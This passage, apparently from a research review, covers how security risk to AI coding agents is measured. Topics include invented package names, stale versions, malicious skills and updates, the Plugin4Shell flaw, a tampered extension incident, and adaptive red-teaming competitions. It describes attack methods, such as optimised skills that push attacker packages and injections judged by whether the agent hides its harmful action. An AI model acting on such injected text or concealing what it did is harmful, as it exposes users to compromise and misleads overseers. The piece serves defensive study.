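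Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a program that checks package names, sources and versions before an installation command runs. It caught 10 of 11 scenarios, though they built it with those scenarios in mind. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages.

### Invented package names

In the setup tests, the attacker supplied the wrong package name, but a model can also invent one. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), which Churilov describes in detail. They gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a language model. They then extracted the names of the packages that the resulting 576,000 code samples installed or imported, and looked for each name in lists from PyPI and npm. On average, 5.2 per cent of package references from commercial models and 21.7 per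 cent of those from open-source models named packages that did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Churilov tested five newer models with the same questions in April 2026. The rates ranged from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 4.80 per cent, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. The best commercial models had not improved on GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 3.59 per cent in the original study. Two of the five models are small and cheap, and the results may not hold for the larger models that developers use in agents.

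The measured rate depends on the method of checking package names. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, 4.6 to 6.1 per cent, because they used an old list of packages and treated some correct code as wrong. The second error arose because the name a Python program imports can differ from the name of the package that provides it. Checking the live registries and allowing for these differences cut every model's rate by about a fifth.

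How often models invent packages also depends on the questions they are given. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found almost no invented packages when modern coding models worked on realistic programming tasks. The models Churilov tested also made fewer mistakes on questions from Stack Overflow than on questions written by a language model.

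**Names that attackers could use.** Of the 2,282 nonexistent package names in Churilov's results, 25 became real packages within six months, and at least one of those contained malware. That 1 per cent understates what an attacker could achieve by choosing names carefully. The 104 names that all five models invented make up less than 5 per cent of the total but account for 42 per cent of the references to nonexistent packages. Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of these 104 names.

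Churilov counts only package names that did not exist when the model produced them, so his rate excludes recommendations of existing lookalikes, even malicious ones. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the hallucinated names already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, so checking only that a package exists would not have caught them.

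An agent with access to a package registry can look up a name before using it, which code-generation tests don't measure. There is little evidence on whether this helps. Djire and colleagues (2026), as cited in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), found that giving models retrieved information reduced invented packages in 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. Bagmar and Saraf ran a small check with a project that used the Celery library but did not name its package. All seven models found the right package in every run, but this was an easy case because Celery is well known.

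None of these studies measures how often an agent with registry access installs a package whose name it invented during ordinary work. Checking that a name is in the registry stops helping once an attacker has registered it, because the lookup will then find a package.

### Stale and vulnerable versions

An agent can choose the right package but an old version, often because that version appeared in its training data. Sharma and colleagues measured this with 60 programming tasks, ten in each of six package ecosystems. None of the tasks mentioned a dependency. The researchers called a version stale if the agent's declaration did not resolve to the latest release.

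Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29 per cent), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39 per cent). Many of these cases involved GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds, where each agent declared a stale version in all 30 of its runs. Without those runs, the rates were 10 per cent for Opus and 22 per cent for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared a stale version in npm or PyPI, where they mostly used commands that select the newest release.

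Looking up the version helped agents avoid stale packages. In Maven, a Java ecosystem, Opus queried the registry in 24 of 30 runs and declared a stale version in 6. DeepSeek queried it in 14 and declared a stale version in 19.

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks every dependency that an agent declares and blocks those that are stale or do not exist. With YUL running, Opus ended up with the latest release in 93 per cent of the runs where it had first written a stale version, and DeepSeek did so in 96 per cent. In 11 runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's correction as a possible prompt injection. OpenCode had passed the correction on as a tool error, whereas Claude Code tells the model to treat such messages as coming from the user.

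A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable, and some agents chose an older version for compatibility. The newest version is also not always the safest. Bagmar and Saraf mention the 2026 compromise of the LiteLLM package, in which users downloaded malicious new versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours. An agent that always takes the latest release is more exposed to this kind of attack.

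*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents added or updated a dependency in a pull request, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46 per cent of the time, compared with 1.64 per cent for people. A fixed version was available for 87 per cent of the agents' vulnerable choices.

In all 270 of Bagmar and Saraf's test runs, agents installed the vulnerable version that the project had already specified. Bagmar and Saraf describe this as the mechanism behind Singla and colleagues' result, but the agents in Singla and colleagues' pull requests often chose the versions themselves, so the two studies measure different behaviour.

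Changing a specified version can break a project, so installing that version and warning the user may be reasonable. Opus 4.8 did this in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, and no other model did. A warning after installation is useless against code that runs during installation. It helps more with a vulnerability that is harmless until the program uses the flawed code, so testers should report these warnings separately.

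### Testing without spreading malware

In an early field test on live registries, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded 214 misnamed packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems (*typosquatting package managers*, 2016). The packages ran a small program on strangers' computers and sent information back to him, in some cases including a record of past installation commands. Researchers can now study how agents behave without using anyone else's computer.

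Bagmar and Saraf hosted their test package on their own server and never uploaded it to a public registry. The package recorded the names but not the values of environment variables, where developers often keep keys. A tester can add protection by running a private copy of the registry and blocking access to the public one. Otherwise, an agent that looks for a misspelled package might find real malware under that name.

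Testers should also avoid publishing invented package names that an attacker could register. Churilov's list of 104 names was public by mistake for about six months. One of them became a real package, which is similar to the rate for names he had never published. But his comparison was too small to detect a rise from about 1 per cent to anything below 10.5 per cent, so it does not show that publishing such lists is safe.

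Measures that keep the test safe can change its result. A private registry should let the test package install normally and show a believable history, or the agent may notice that it is fake. An agent that inspects a harmless package will find nothing wrong. But the obvious key-stealing code in Bagmar and Saraf's package may have been easier to spot than real malware. Testing both kinds of package would show how much an agent relies on inspection. Separate markers for download, installation and first use would show how far each attack got.

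### Would a developer have installed it anyway?

A developer following the same README might install the same package, and then the agent has added no harm. People do make such mistakes. Tschacher's packages ran on computers at 17,289 different internet addresses. That count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people typed the correct names in the same period.

Tschacher's server received 45,334 requests during the experiment, which Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* dates from early November 2015 to late January 2016. Bagmar and Saraf cite the result as 45,334 installations in two weeks.

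Bagmar and Saraf argue that misspelled names, which have worked well against people, are the least effective attack against agents. But they acknowledge that they had no human control group, and they would need to know how people perform on the same projects to test that claim. Singla and colleagues have figures for people, but they could not tell whether the people and the agents were doing similar work.

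A controlled experiment could measure how much harm agents add by randomly assigning developers to set up a project by hand or to supervise an agent, and comparing both groups with an agent working alone. Developers would probably install most of the vulnerable versions too, since Python's installer gives no warning about them. They might also miss a changed hyphen, especially if they copied the command from the README. The experiment would also test Bagmar and Saraf's suggestion that a person may notice the unfamiliar address of an untrusted registry before pressing Enter.

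The participants could not know in advance that the study was about security, because they would then check more carefully than usual. They would work in the same isolated environment as the agents, and the researchers would explain the purpose afterwards. With one project per person, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between installation rates of 10 and 20 per cent.

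## Measuring exposure through skills, plug-ins and updates

A package is usually added to a project because one task needs it, but add-ons that developers install for the agent itself stay in place for every later task. These add-ons include skills; plug-ins, which can bundle skills with tools and other code; and extensions, which add functions to a code editor. Their developers can change them later through updates, which many products download automatically.

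A malicious skill works by influencing the model, so a tester can run it many times and report how often the agent follows its instructions. A flaw in the product itself, such as failing to check that an update is genuine, can let an attacker in regardless of what the model does. An attack on such a flaw may work on nearly every affected copy until the vendor fixes it and on none afterwards, so a success rate is not very informative. It is more useful to measure how many copies are affected and for how long.

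### Skills that recommend the attacker's package

Models sometimes invent package names without any attacker involved. Two studies from May 2026 tested whether a skill can turn that weakness into an attack.

In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to recommend `awesome_request`, a package that an attacker would register. They loaded skills into five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and asked ordinary Python questions from the collection that Spracklen and colleagues used. An attack succeeded if the answer imported the package, gave a command to install it or listed it as a dependency. The models only wrote answers, so the study measures recommendations rather than installations.

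The simplest skill openly recommended the package. In the main attack, another model wrote an addition to the skill in the style of a company security rule. That model revised the addition based on the target's answers and reused approaches that had worked. The table gives the success rates on two of the four sets of questions.

| Model | Model-written questions: open recommendation | Model-written questions: main attack | Stack Overflow questions: open recommendation | Stack Overflow questions: main attack |
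|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 39.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.5% | 21.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100% | 27.6% | 62.1% |

The rate for this particular name would presumably be close to zero without a malicious skill. With an ordinary skill, the models named some nonexistent package in 0 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the model and questions.

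An implausible package name gave little protection. Under the main attack, a misspelling of the real package `requests` succeeded in 61 to 100 per cent of cases. When the skill openly recommended the misspelling, the models often corrected it, and the success rate was at most 14 per cent. Four of the five models accepted a meaningless string of letters more often than the misspelling.

These rates are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. The researchers switched off the parts of their method that penalise suspicious wording, so a skill that also had to escape notice might do worse. The test sets also appear to be small. The percentages for the largest Qwen model on the model-written questions are consistent with a set of 32, and even 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true rate of about 90 per cent. The researchers claim that their attack beat the simpler methods in every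 setting, but their results include exceptions. On recent Stack Overflow questions, for example, an automated search over fixed types of wording succeeded against Phi-4-mini in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for the main attack.

### Skills that never name a package

The skills in *Harmless Yet Harmful* encourage the model to be imaginative and thorough, which leads it to name more packages that don't exist. The skills contain no package names and no openly hostile instructions.

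The researchers started with an ordinary skill from a public marketplace. A program altered it over 50 rounds, keeping the versions that produced the most invented package names. This search used 5 per cent of the questions, and the test used the rest. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of answers containing an invented package rose from 3.5 to 57.8 per cent on questions about long-popular packages and from 4.5 to 79.0 per cent on questions about recently popular ones. On the questions about long-popular packages, the share rose less for other models, from 5.2 to 12.3 per cent for the 14B version of Qwen, from 8.9 to 27.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, and from 37.2 to 51.4 per cent for Nemotron 3 Nano.

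A second version of the attack, rewritten to look natural, raised the 32B model's rate only to 8.3 per cent. It had a larger effect on installation commands, where the rate for invented names rose from 4.4 to 23.1 per cent. The two measures are hard to compare because they cannot be percentages of the same set of answers. With the natural-looking skill, 10.6 per cent of Gemma's answers contained an invented package, but the rate for installation commands was 63.9 per cent, even though any answer with an invented name in an installation command also contains an invented package.

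The study also tested agents that could carry out installations. With the ordinary skill, they did so in 1 to 3 per cent of cases. With the optimised skill, the rate was 90.8 per cent in Claude Code, 82.3 per cent in OpenHands and 60.3 per cent in OpenCode. (The rates of 28 to 43 per cent in the previous section came from the natural-looking version.) The Claude Code result probably didn't come from a Claude model, because the paper's default model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and no other is named for this test.

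The two studies therefore don't show how current products would behave with the models their users normally choose. To find out, a tester could run the same tasks in each product with no skill, the original skill and the altered skill, and count installations from a private registry. The resulting rate would apply only to people who had installed the altered skill, and the number of people who do so would need to be measured separately.

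### Plugin4Shell and unverified updates

Reviewing an add-on before installing it helps only if its code stays the same. Plug-in marketplaces therefore pin a plug-in to the reviewed version by recording an identifier computed from its contents. The agent should then install only that version.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a failure of this check in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version of a plug-in but did not verify that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plug-in's repository, whether the original author or an attacker who had taken it over, could supply different code while the pin still appeared intact. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex updated plug-ins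 in the background by default, so the replacement could arrive without any action by the user.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its own hosting service blocks the misleading version names the attack depends on. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plug-ins from other hosts. GitHub's block reduces the number of exposed users, but the agent still lacks the check.

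The headline from AIR, which sells protection for add-ons, refers to millions of affected agents. However, an attacker could have reached only users who had a suitable plug-in, on a host that allowed the attack, from a repository the attacker controlled. AIR's working demonstrations against all four products show that the flaw was real, but not how many users met those conditions.

### The malicious Claude Code extension

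In October 2026, a real attacker used an update channel. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available on Cursor's extension marketplace from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October. Cursor said no more than 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so the model could not refuse to run it.

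Later accounts corrected where the malicious copies were hosted and which versions were affected, both of which matter for measuring exposure. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) placed the malicious copy on Open VSX, an independent store that serves several editors. According to Cursor's later incident report, as described in TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attacker put the copies directly into the cache behind Cursor's marketplace, without compromising Open VSX or Anthropic's genuine extension. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, but a revised notice in Japanese, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added version 2.1.312. A company that searched only for 2.1.313 could have missed infected machines.

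Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* traces the incident to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks AI, which exposed it. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of agent sessions, some of which contained credentials, and gained access to further Cursor systems. The attacker then used a stolen internal credential to alter the marketplace, so the cause lay outside both the model and the extension's original code.

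The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many users received the extension and does not measure how many machines the attacker controlled. The extension added the attacker's key for remote login, installed a program that would survive a restart and sent details about the machine to the attacker. Cursor says remote login would have failed on most machines because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on the login service. Phorion, the security company that analysed the code, warned that this would not protect a Mac with remote login already enabled. Counts of copies received, machines that sent data and machines open to remote login would therefore differ.

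### Measuring a flaw

| Measure | Plugin4Shell | Malicious Claude Code extension |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Claude Code before 2.1.179 and Codex before 0.146.0; Copilot and Gemini CLI had no fix on 18 September | 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 for Windows and macOS, from Cursor's marketplace |
| Vendor's response | Two vendors released fixes after AIR's report in June | Cursor removed the extension on the day it appeared |
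| Time exposed | Until each user installs a fixed version | About 11 hours for new installations, longer on machines that nobody cleaned |
| Number exposed | Users with a suitable plug-in; no count | At most 5,000 users |

Users can check whether their own machines are exposed if a report names the **affected versions**, the operating system, the download source and any setting the attack needs. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) gives a simple example, a flaw in Claude Code's editor extensions that let malicious websites connect to them. Version 1.0.24 fixed the flaw, and the extension stores no longer offer any vulnerable version.

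**Time to patch** runs from the first report to a complete fix. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* gives dates for one flaw that affected several AI code editors. Koi reported it to Cursor on 24 November 2025, and Cursor had fixed it by 1 December, seven days later. Google received the report on 23 November, rejected it twice, accepted it on 26 November and marked it as fixed on 1 January 2026. That is 39 days after the report and 36 days after acceptance. The 39-day figure is the better measure of users' exposure, because they were already vulnerable before Google accepted the report. A partial fix on 26 December did not end the exposure, because vulnerable entries remained.

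**Time exposed** is usually longer than time to patch, because people take time to update. Suppose 1,000 machines have a vulnerable version when the vendor releases a fix. If 700 of them update after two days and the other 300 after 30 days, the first group accumulates 1,400 machine-days of exposure and the second 9,000. The slower 30 per cent account for 87 per cent of the total. Automatic updates shorten this exposure, but they also deliver a malicious update faster. A tester should therefore report how quickly a product installs fixes and, separately, whether it verifies what it installs.

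The **number of installations** is hard to estimate from public download counts. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports one victim of a fake programming extension that showed 54,000 downloads, compared with 61,000 for the genuine one. Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces* reports that a plan recovered from the attackers included a script to inflate the fake extension's downloads to 50,000. A vendor's records of distinct users who received a version are better evidence, and its records of machines that ran the code are better still.

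### Why vulnerability counts do not rank products

When researchers publish a vulnerability, it often receives a number in a public catalogue called CVE. The number of CVE entries is an unreliable way to compare products, because it depends on who looks for flaws and on what each vendor agrees is a flaw.

ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* describes GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz reported to six vendors. A malicious repository could disguise a link to a sensitive file as an ordinary project file, so an agent could write outside the project. Amazon and Cursor each fixed the problem and recorded a CVE. Anthropic rejected the report, saying that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz objected that Claude Code's approval prompt showed the harmless-looking file, even though the model had recognised the real target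 in its reasoning. Current versions of Claude Code resolve such links. A count of CVEs would include GhostApproval for Cursor but not for Claude Code, although Wiz demonstrated it on both.

The number of CVEs also depends on how closely researchers have examined a product. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* lists five CVEs for Cursor from one coordinated disclosure. An equally unsafe product that nobody had examined so closely would have a shorter list. The count also leaves out how severe each flaw is and how many people are exposed to it. It might also omit incidents such as the October attack, which began with stolen credentials rather than a programming error in the editor.

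### From a success rate to expected compromises

For attacks that depend on the model, an organisation can estimate how many compromises to expect by leaving the cost out of the earlier formula for expected loss:

expected compromises = tasks run × share of tasks that meet a live attack × success rate

A live attack is one that a real attacker has placed where the agent will encounter it. Suppose an organisation runs a million agent tasks a year, one in 10,000 meets a live attack, and 2 per cent of those attacks succeed. The organisation should expect two compromises a year.

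The success rate in this example might be wrong by a factor of five, which would change the expected number of compromises by the same factor. The share of tasks exposed to an attack could be wrong by much more. The organisation should expect 20 compromises a year if that share is one in 1,000, but one every 50 years if it is one in a million.

The share of tasks that contain an attack can affect the number of compromises more than how well an agent resists attacks. Suppose one agent handles public bug reports, where one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and 1 per cent of attacks succeed. Another works only on internal code, where one task in 100,000 contains an attack, and 5 per cent succeed. Per million tasks, the first agent would be compromised 10 times on average and the second 0.5 times, even though attacks on the second are five times as likely to succeed.

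Flaws such as Plugin4Shell need a different calculation, because the number of compromises they cause depends little on the number of tasks. The expected number of compromises is the number of exposed installations multiplied by the chance that an attack reaches each one and works. One attack can also compromise many installations at once. If an organisation with 5,000 users has a 1 per cent chance each year that a malicious update compromises all of them, the expected number is 50 a year, but the actual number would be zero in most years and 5,000 in a year with such an update.

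### How often agents meet real attacks

Field evidence shows that attackers target these tools, but most of it can't be used to calculate the share that the formula needs. Cybernews reports that researchers at Koi Security found 24 malicious extensions within about a month in 2025, aimed at users of Cursor, Windsurf and VS Code. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) describes a fake assistant that appeared on Microsoft's official marketplace on 27 January 2026 and gave an attacker remote access. Microsoft has since removed it. Both reports count malicious items, but calculating a share also requires the number of users who installed them and the total number of installations.

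AIR's figures come closer to measuring reach. The company says that a malicious skill it built as an experiment spread to more than 26,000 agents, and that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. The experiment shows that a harmful skill can spread widely, but AIR ran the attack itself, so the result does not show how often criminal attacks occur. The 134,000 figure counts agents exposed to a takeover, not necessarily agents that ran harmful code.

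*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found 43 attacks planted in text on GitHub. Most agents may never open the pages that contain them, but a single attack on a popular project could reach thousands of agents. Frequency also changes over time. According to TecnoAndroid, Wiz considers the Cursor breach part of what it calls Black October, a series of attacks on AI developer platforms. A measurement from September would therefore have been a poor guide to October.

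A company could estimate the share of its own tasks that contain an attack by taking a random sample of completed tasks and examining everything the agents read or installed. If it examined 10,000 tasks and found no attack, the true share could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If 2 per cent of attacks succeed, a company running a million tasks a year could still have up to six compromises. The estimate assumes that reviewers would recognise every attack in the sample. They would probably catch an openly hostile instruction more reliably than a skill containing only an instruction to be thorough.

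## Testing with attackers who adapt

Most of the success rates so far come from static benchmarks, in which the tester prepares the attacks in advance and uses the same ones on every agent. A real attacker whose text fails can change it and try again. Some tests therefore use an adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes the attack after seeing how the target responds. These tests can find weaknesses that fixed attacks miss, but they are harder to repeat, and their results depend heavily on the attacker.

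### Why a low score on fixed attacks can mislead

A low success rate for fixed attacks may only mean that the model has learned to recognise them, or that nobody wrote them for that agent. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences in general have to be tested against attackers who tailor their attacks to them.

Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, published results from a fixed test and an adaptive one. The fixed test used a single message template, written as if it came from the user, that asked the agent to carry out the attacker's goal first. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this worked on Beam in 3.1 per cent of 949 runs on one benchmark and 3.6 per cent of 560 runs on another. Gray Swan then tested Beam with Shade, the automated attacker from Anthropic's coding test, allowing up to 200 attempts per scenario. In prompt injection and three other areas,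 single attempts rarely worked, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

The comparison shows that the fixed test revealed little about a persistent attacker, and Reflection itself warns that the fixed test does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt. The comparison doesn't show how much adapting helped, because the two tests used different scenarios and harnesses, and 200 attempts will find more successful attacks than a single attempt even without adaptation.

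Of the models that Reflection tested without a protective prompt, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no successful attacks on either benchmark. The first benchmark included 949 runs, so the result suggests that this template works against the model less than about 0.3 per cent of the time on tasks like these, but a different template could work more often.

Fixed attacks also become dated. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark from the attacks in a 2025 competition. At the time, its attacks had success rates of nearly 100 per cent against every agent they tested. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The models may have become much more secure, but developers had also had a year to learn what such attacks look like.

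### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan held a public competition with support from AI companies and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The results appeared in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents, 18 agents using other tools, and 8 agents operating a graphical interface. Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

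The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects, pull request reviews and the opening parts of real coding sessions. Each scenario left a gap for the attacker's text in a place an outsider might control, such as a comment, a configuration file or a pull request description.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal it in its final answer. A program checked whether the agent had run the target command or changed the target files. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and each score had to pass a threshold of 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

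The concealment test lowered some models' rates more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and about 53 per cent of those also passed the check on the final answer, for an overall rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5 per cent, and only 23.7 per cent of its harmful actions passed the check, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts. Gemini looks about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus when success requires concealment, but only about 8 times as vulnerable when the harmful action alone counts as success. Testers should publish both rates, because a stolen key is just as useful to the attacker if the agent mentions the theft afterwards.

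**What the attackers knew.** Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, including which tools the agent had already used, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. An outsider posting an issue on a stranger's project would have to guess most of this. The researchers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is too strong, because the rates average over all attempts, including beginners' mistakes and failed experiments. A skilled attacker with the same information could succeed considerably more often than the average.

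Participants successfully attacked all 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios that remained after four pilot scenarios were excluded, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Across all models, attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.13 per cent for graphical interfaces and 4.82 per cent for other tools.

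The researchers suggest that coding had the lowest rate because its scenarios came from real sessions and so resembled the models' safety training. The harmful goals in those scenarios may also have been harder to reach.

These rates do not describe current products. The models all date from 2025, and the organisers asked vendors to disable their filters. Most models also ran with thinking switched off, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.

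Participants could choose which model to attack, so some models received more attempts than others. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default, so the models' reputations should have had little influence on the choice. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. The researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, and they conclude that the differences in success rate come from the models.

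However, the number of attackers is a poor measure of effort, because about 50 people accounted for 88 per cent of the activity. The rate for Opus 4.5 is too low if the best of them gave up on it early for easier targets, and may be too high if they stayed for the challenge. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain the whole 17-fold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could easily explain the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0 per cent) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3 per cent).

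### Attacks on strong models work on weak ones

After the competition, the researchers tested transfer, meaning whether an attack developed against one model also works against another. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. They skipped attacks that needed images when testing models that could not process images.

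| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success against other models | Success against Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | At least half worked again |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | More than 10% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | More than 10% on every model except Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

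Attacks transferred mainly from robust models to weaker ones. Those that had beaten the most robust model worked on every other model at least 44 per cent of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen almost never worked on the strongest Claude models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, also emphasises this pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

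The researchers think that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The choice of scenarios may also explain part of the pattern. The 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 all come from the minority of scenarios in which someone broke it, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would separate the two explanations. Participants also reused ideas across models during the competition, so some attacks had in effect already been developed on several models.

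A static benchmark built from attacks that worked on a weak model will show a success rate close to zero against a strong model, even if other attacks beat the strong model regularly. Opus 4.5 would have looked invulnerable if tested only with attacks that had worked on Qwen, but attacks that had already beaten it would have succeeded at least 50 per cent of the time.

Combining attacks developed against many models does not remove the problem, because most of the successful attacks come from weak models. The six largest sources provided 63 per cent of the 2,679 attacks, while Opus 4.5 provided 44, or 1.6 per cent. About 67 attacks in the full set succeeded against Opus 4.5, a rate of 2.5 per cent, and at least 22 of them were among the 44 developed against it. Without those 44, its rate would have been at most 1.7 per cent. A new model has this advantage because nobody has yet developed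 attacks against it.

The advantage can be small. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition and had a transfer rate of 16 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks that originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked again, removing them would lower its rate only to about 37 per cent, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

The researchers made only 95 attacks from the dataset public, to avoid giving attackers useful material. All 95 had succeeded against Qwen but against none of the closed models, so anyone who runs them against a closed model from the competition should expect a success rate close to zero. A benchmark's documentation should therefore state which models its attacks had succeeded against, and report results separately for each source.

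### Shade, an automated attacker

Competitions take weeks to run, so developers also use automated attackers. One is Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and ideas from human testers, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5. For its coding test, Anthropic tunes Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier models, then gives it 200 attempts against the new model in each scenario.

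For Beam, Gray Swan started with 85 real sessions from coding agents and personal assistants. It gave each a harmful goal, replayed the session on Beam from the point where outside text entered, and inserted an injection written by Shade. Reflection notes that replaying a session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, and that comparisons between Beam and other models need caution because the injection attacker was trained against Claude models.

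The coding test may not be fully adaptive. Anthropic says its tests measure attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but for coding it only describes refinement against earlier models. It doesn't say whether Shade uses the new model's responses to adjust its attacks during the 200 attempts. Gray Swan claims in *Close the AI Attack Surface* that Shade "adapts, escalates, and chains techniques", but this is a sales page for both Shade and a matching defence, and it doesn't cover Anthropic's settings.

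Shade was trained on other models. If it ignores the new model's responses, the coding test measures how well its attacks transfer to that model, using an attacker instead of a fixed list of texts. If Shade uses the responses, it adapts to the new model, but only within 200 attempts. Either way, Shade is less adapted to the new model than an attacker trained on that model would be.

The arrangement can bias the rate in either direction. Shade gains knowledge that an outsider would lack by training on the same scenarios, which raises the rate. Training on other models lowers it if the new model has different weaknesses. The competition's transfer results suggest the reduction could be large, but they come from fixed texts, and a trained attacker's general methods may transfer better.

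Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 12.71 per cent of attempts with thinking and 45.26 per cent without, compared with 0.31 and 0.29 per cent for Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns that the Sonnet 4.6 rate is not directly comparable because that model was one of those Shade had trained against.

Human attackers provide a partial check. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty in which expert attackers competed for prizes by attacking several models directly. The attackers could not see the models' names. Of the 11 new scenarios, 4 involved coding. In both tests below, the Claude models had thinking turned on and no added safeguards.

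| Model | Shade, coding | Human attackers, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 0.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.1% |

The models ranked in the same order in both tests, and Sonnet 5 was much less vulnerable than Sonnet 4.6 in each, so the improvement is unlikely to be only a result of Shade's training. However, Opus 4.8 was about 23 times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 to Shade and only about 4 times as vulnerable to human attackers. The bounty had four scenarios and very few successful attacks on Sonnet 5, so it can't show which ratio is closer to the truth. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card, so the low Shade rates in the card had not been checked against human attackers.

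A more direct experiment would be to train one copy of Shade on older models and another on the new model, then run both on scenarios neither had seen. The difference between their success rates would show how much the copy trained on older models misses.

### What to fix and report

An adaptive test has no fixed list of attacks to inspect, so readers need a description of the attacker. The table compares the three tests described above.

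| | Public competition | Bounty for Sonnet 5 | Shade coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
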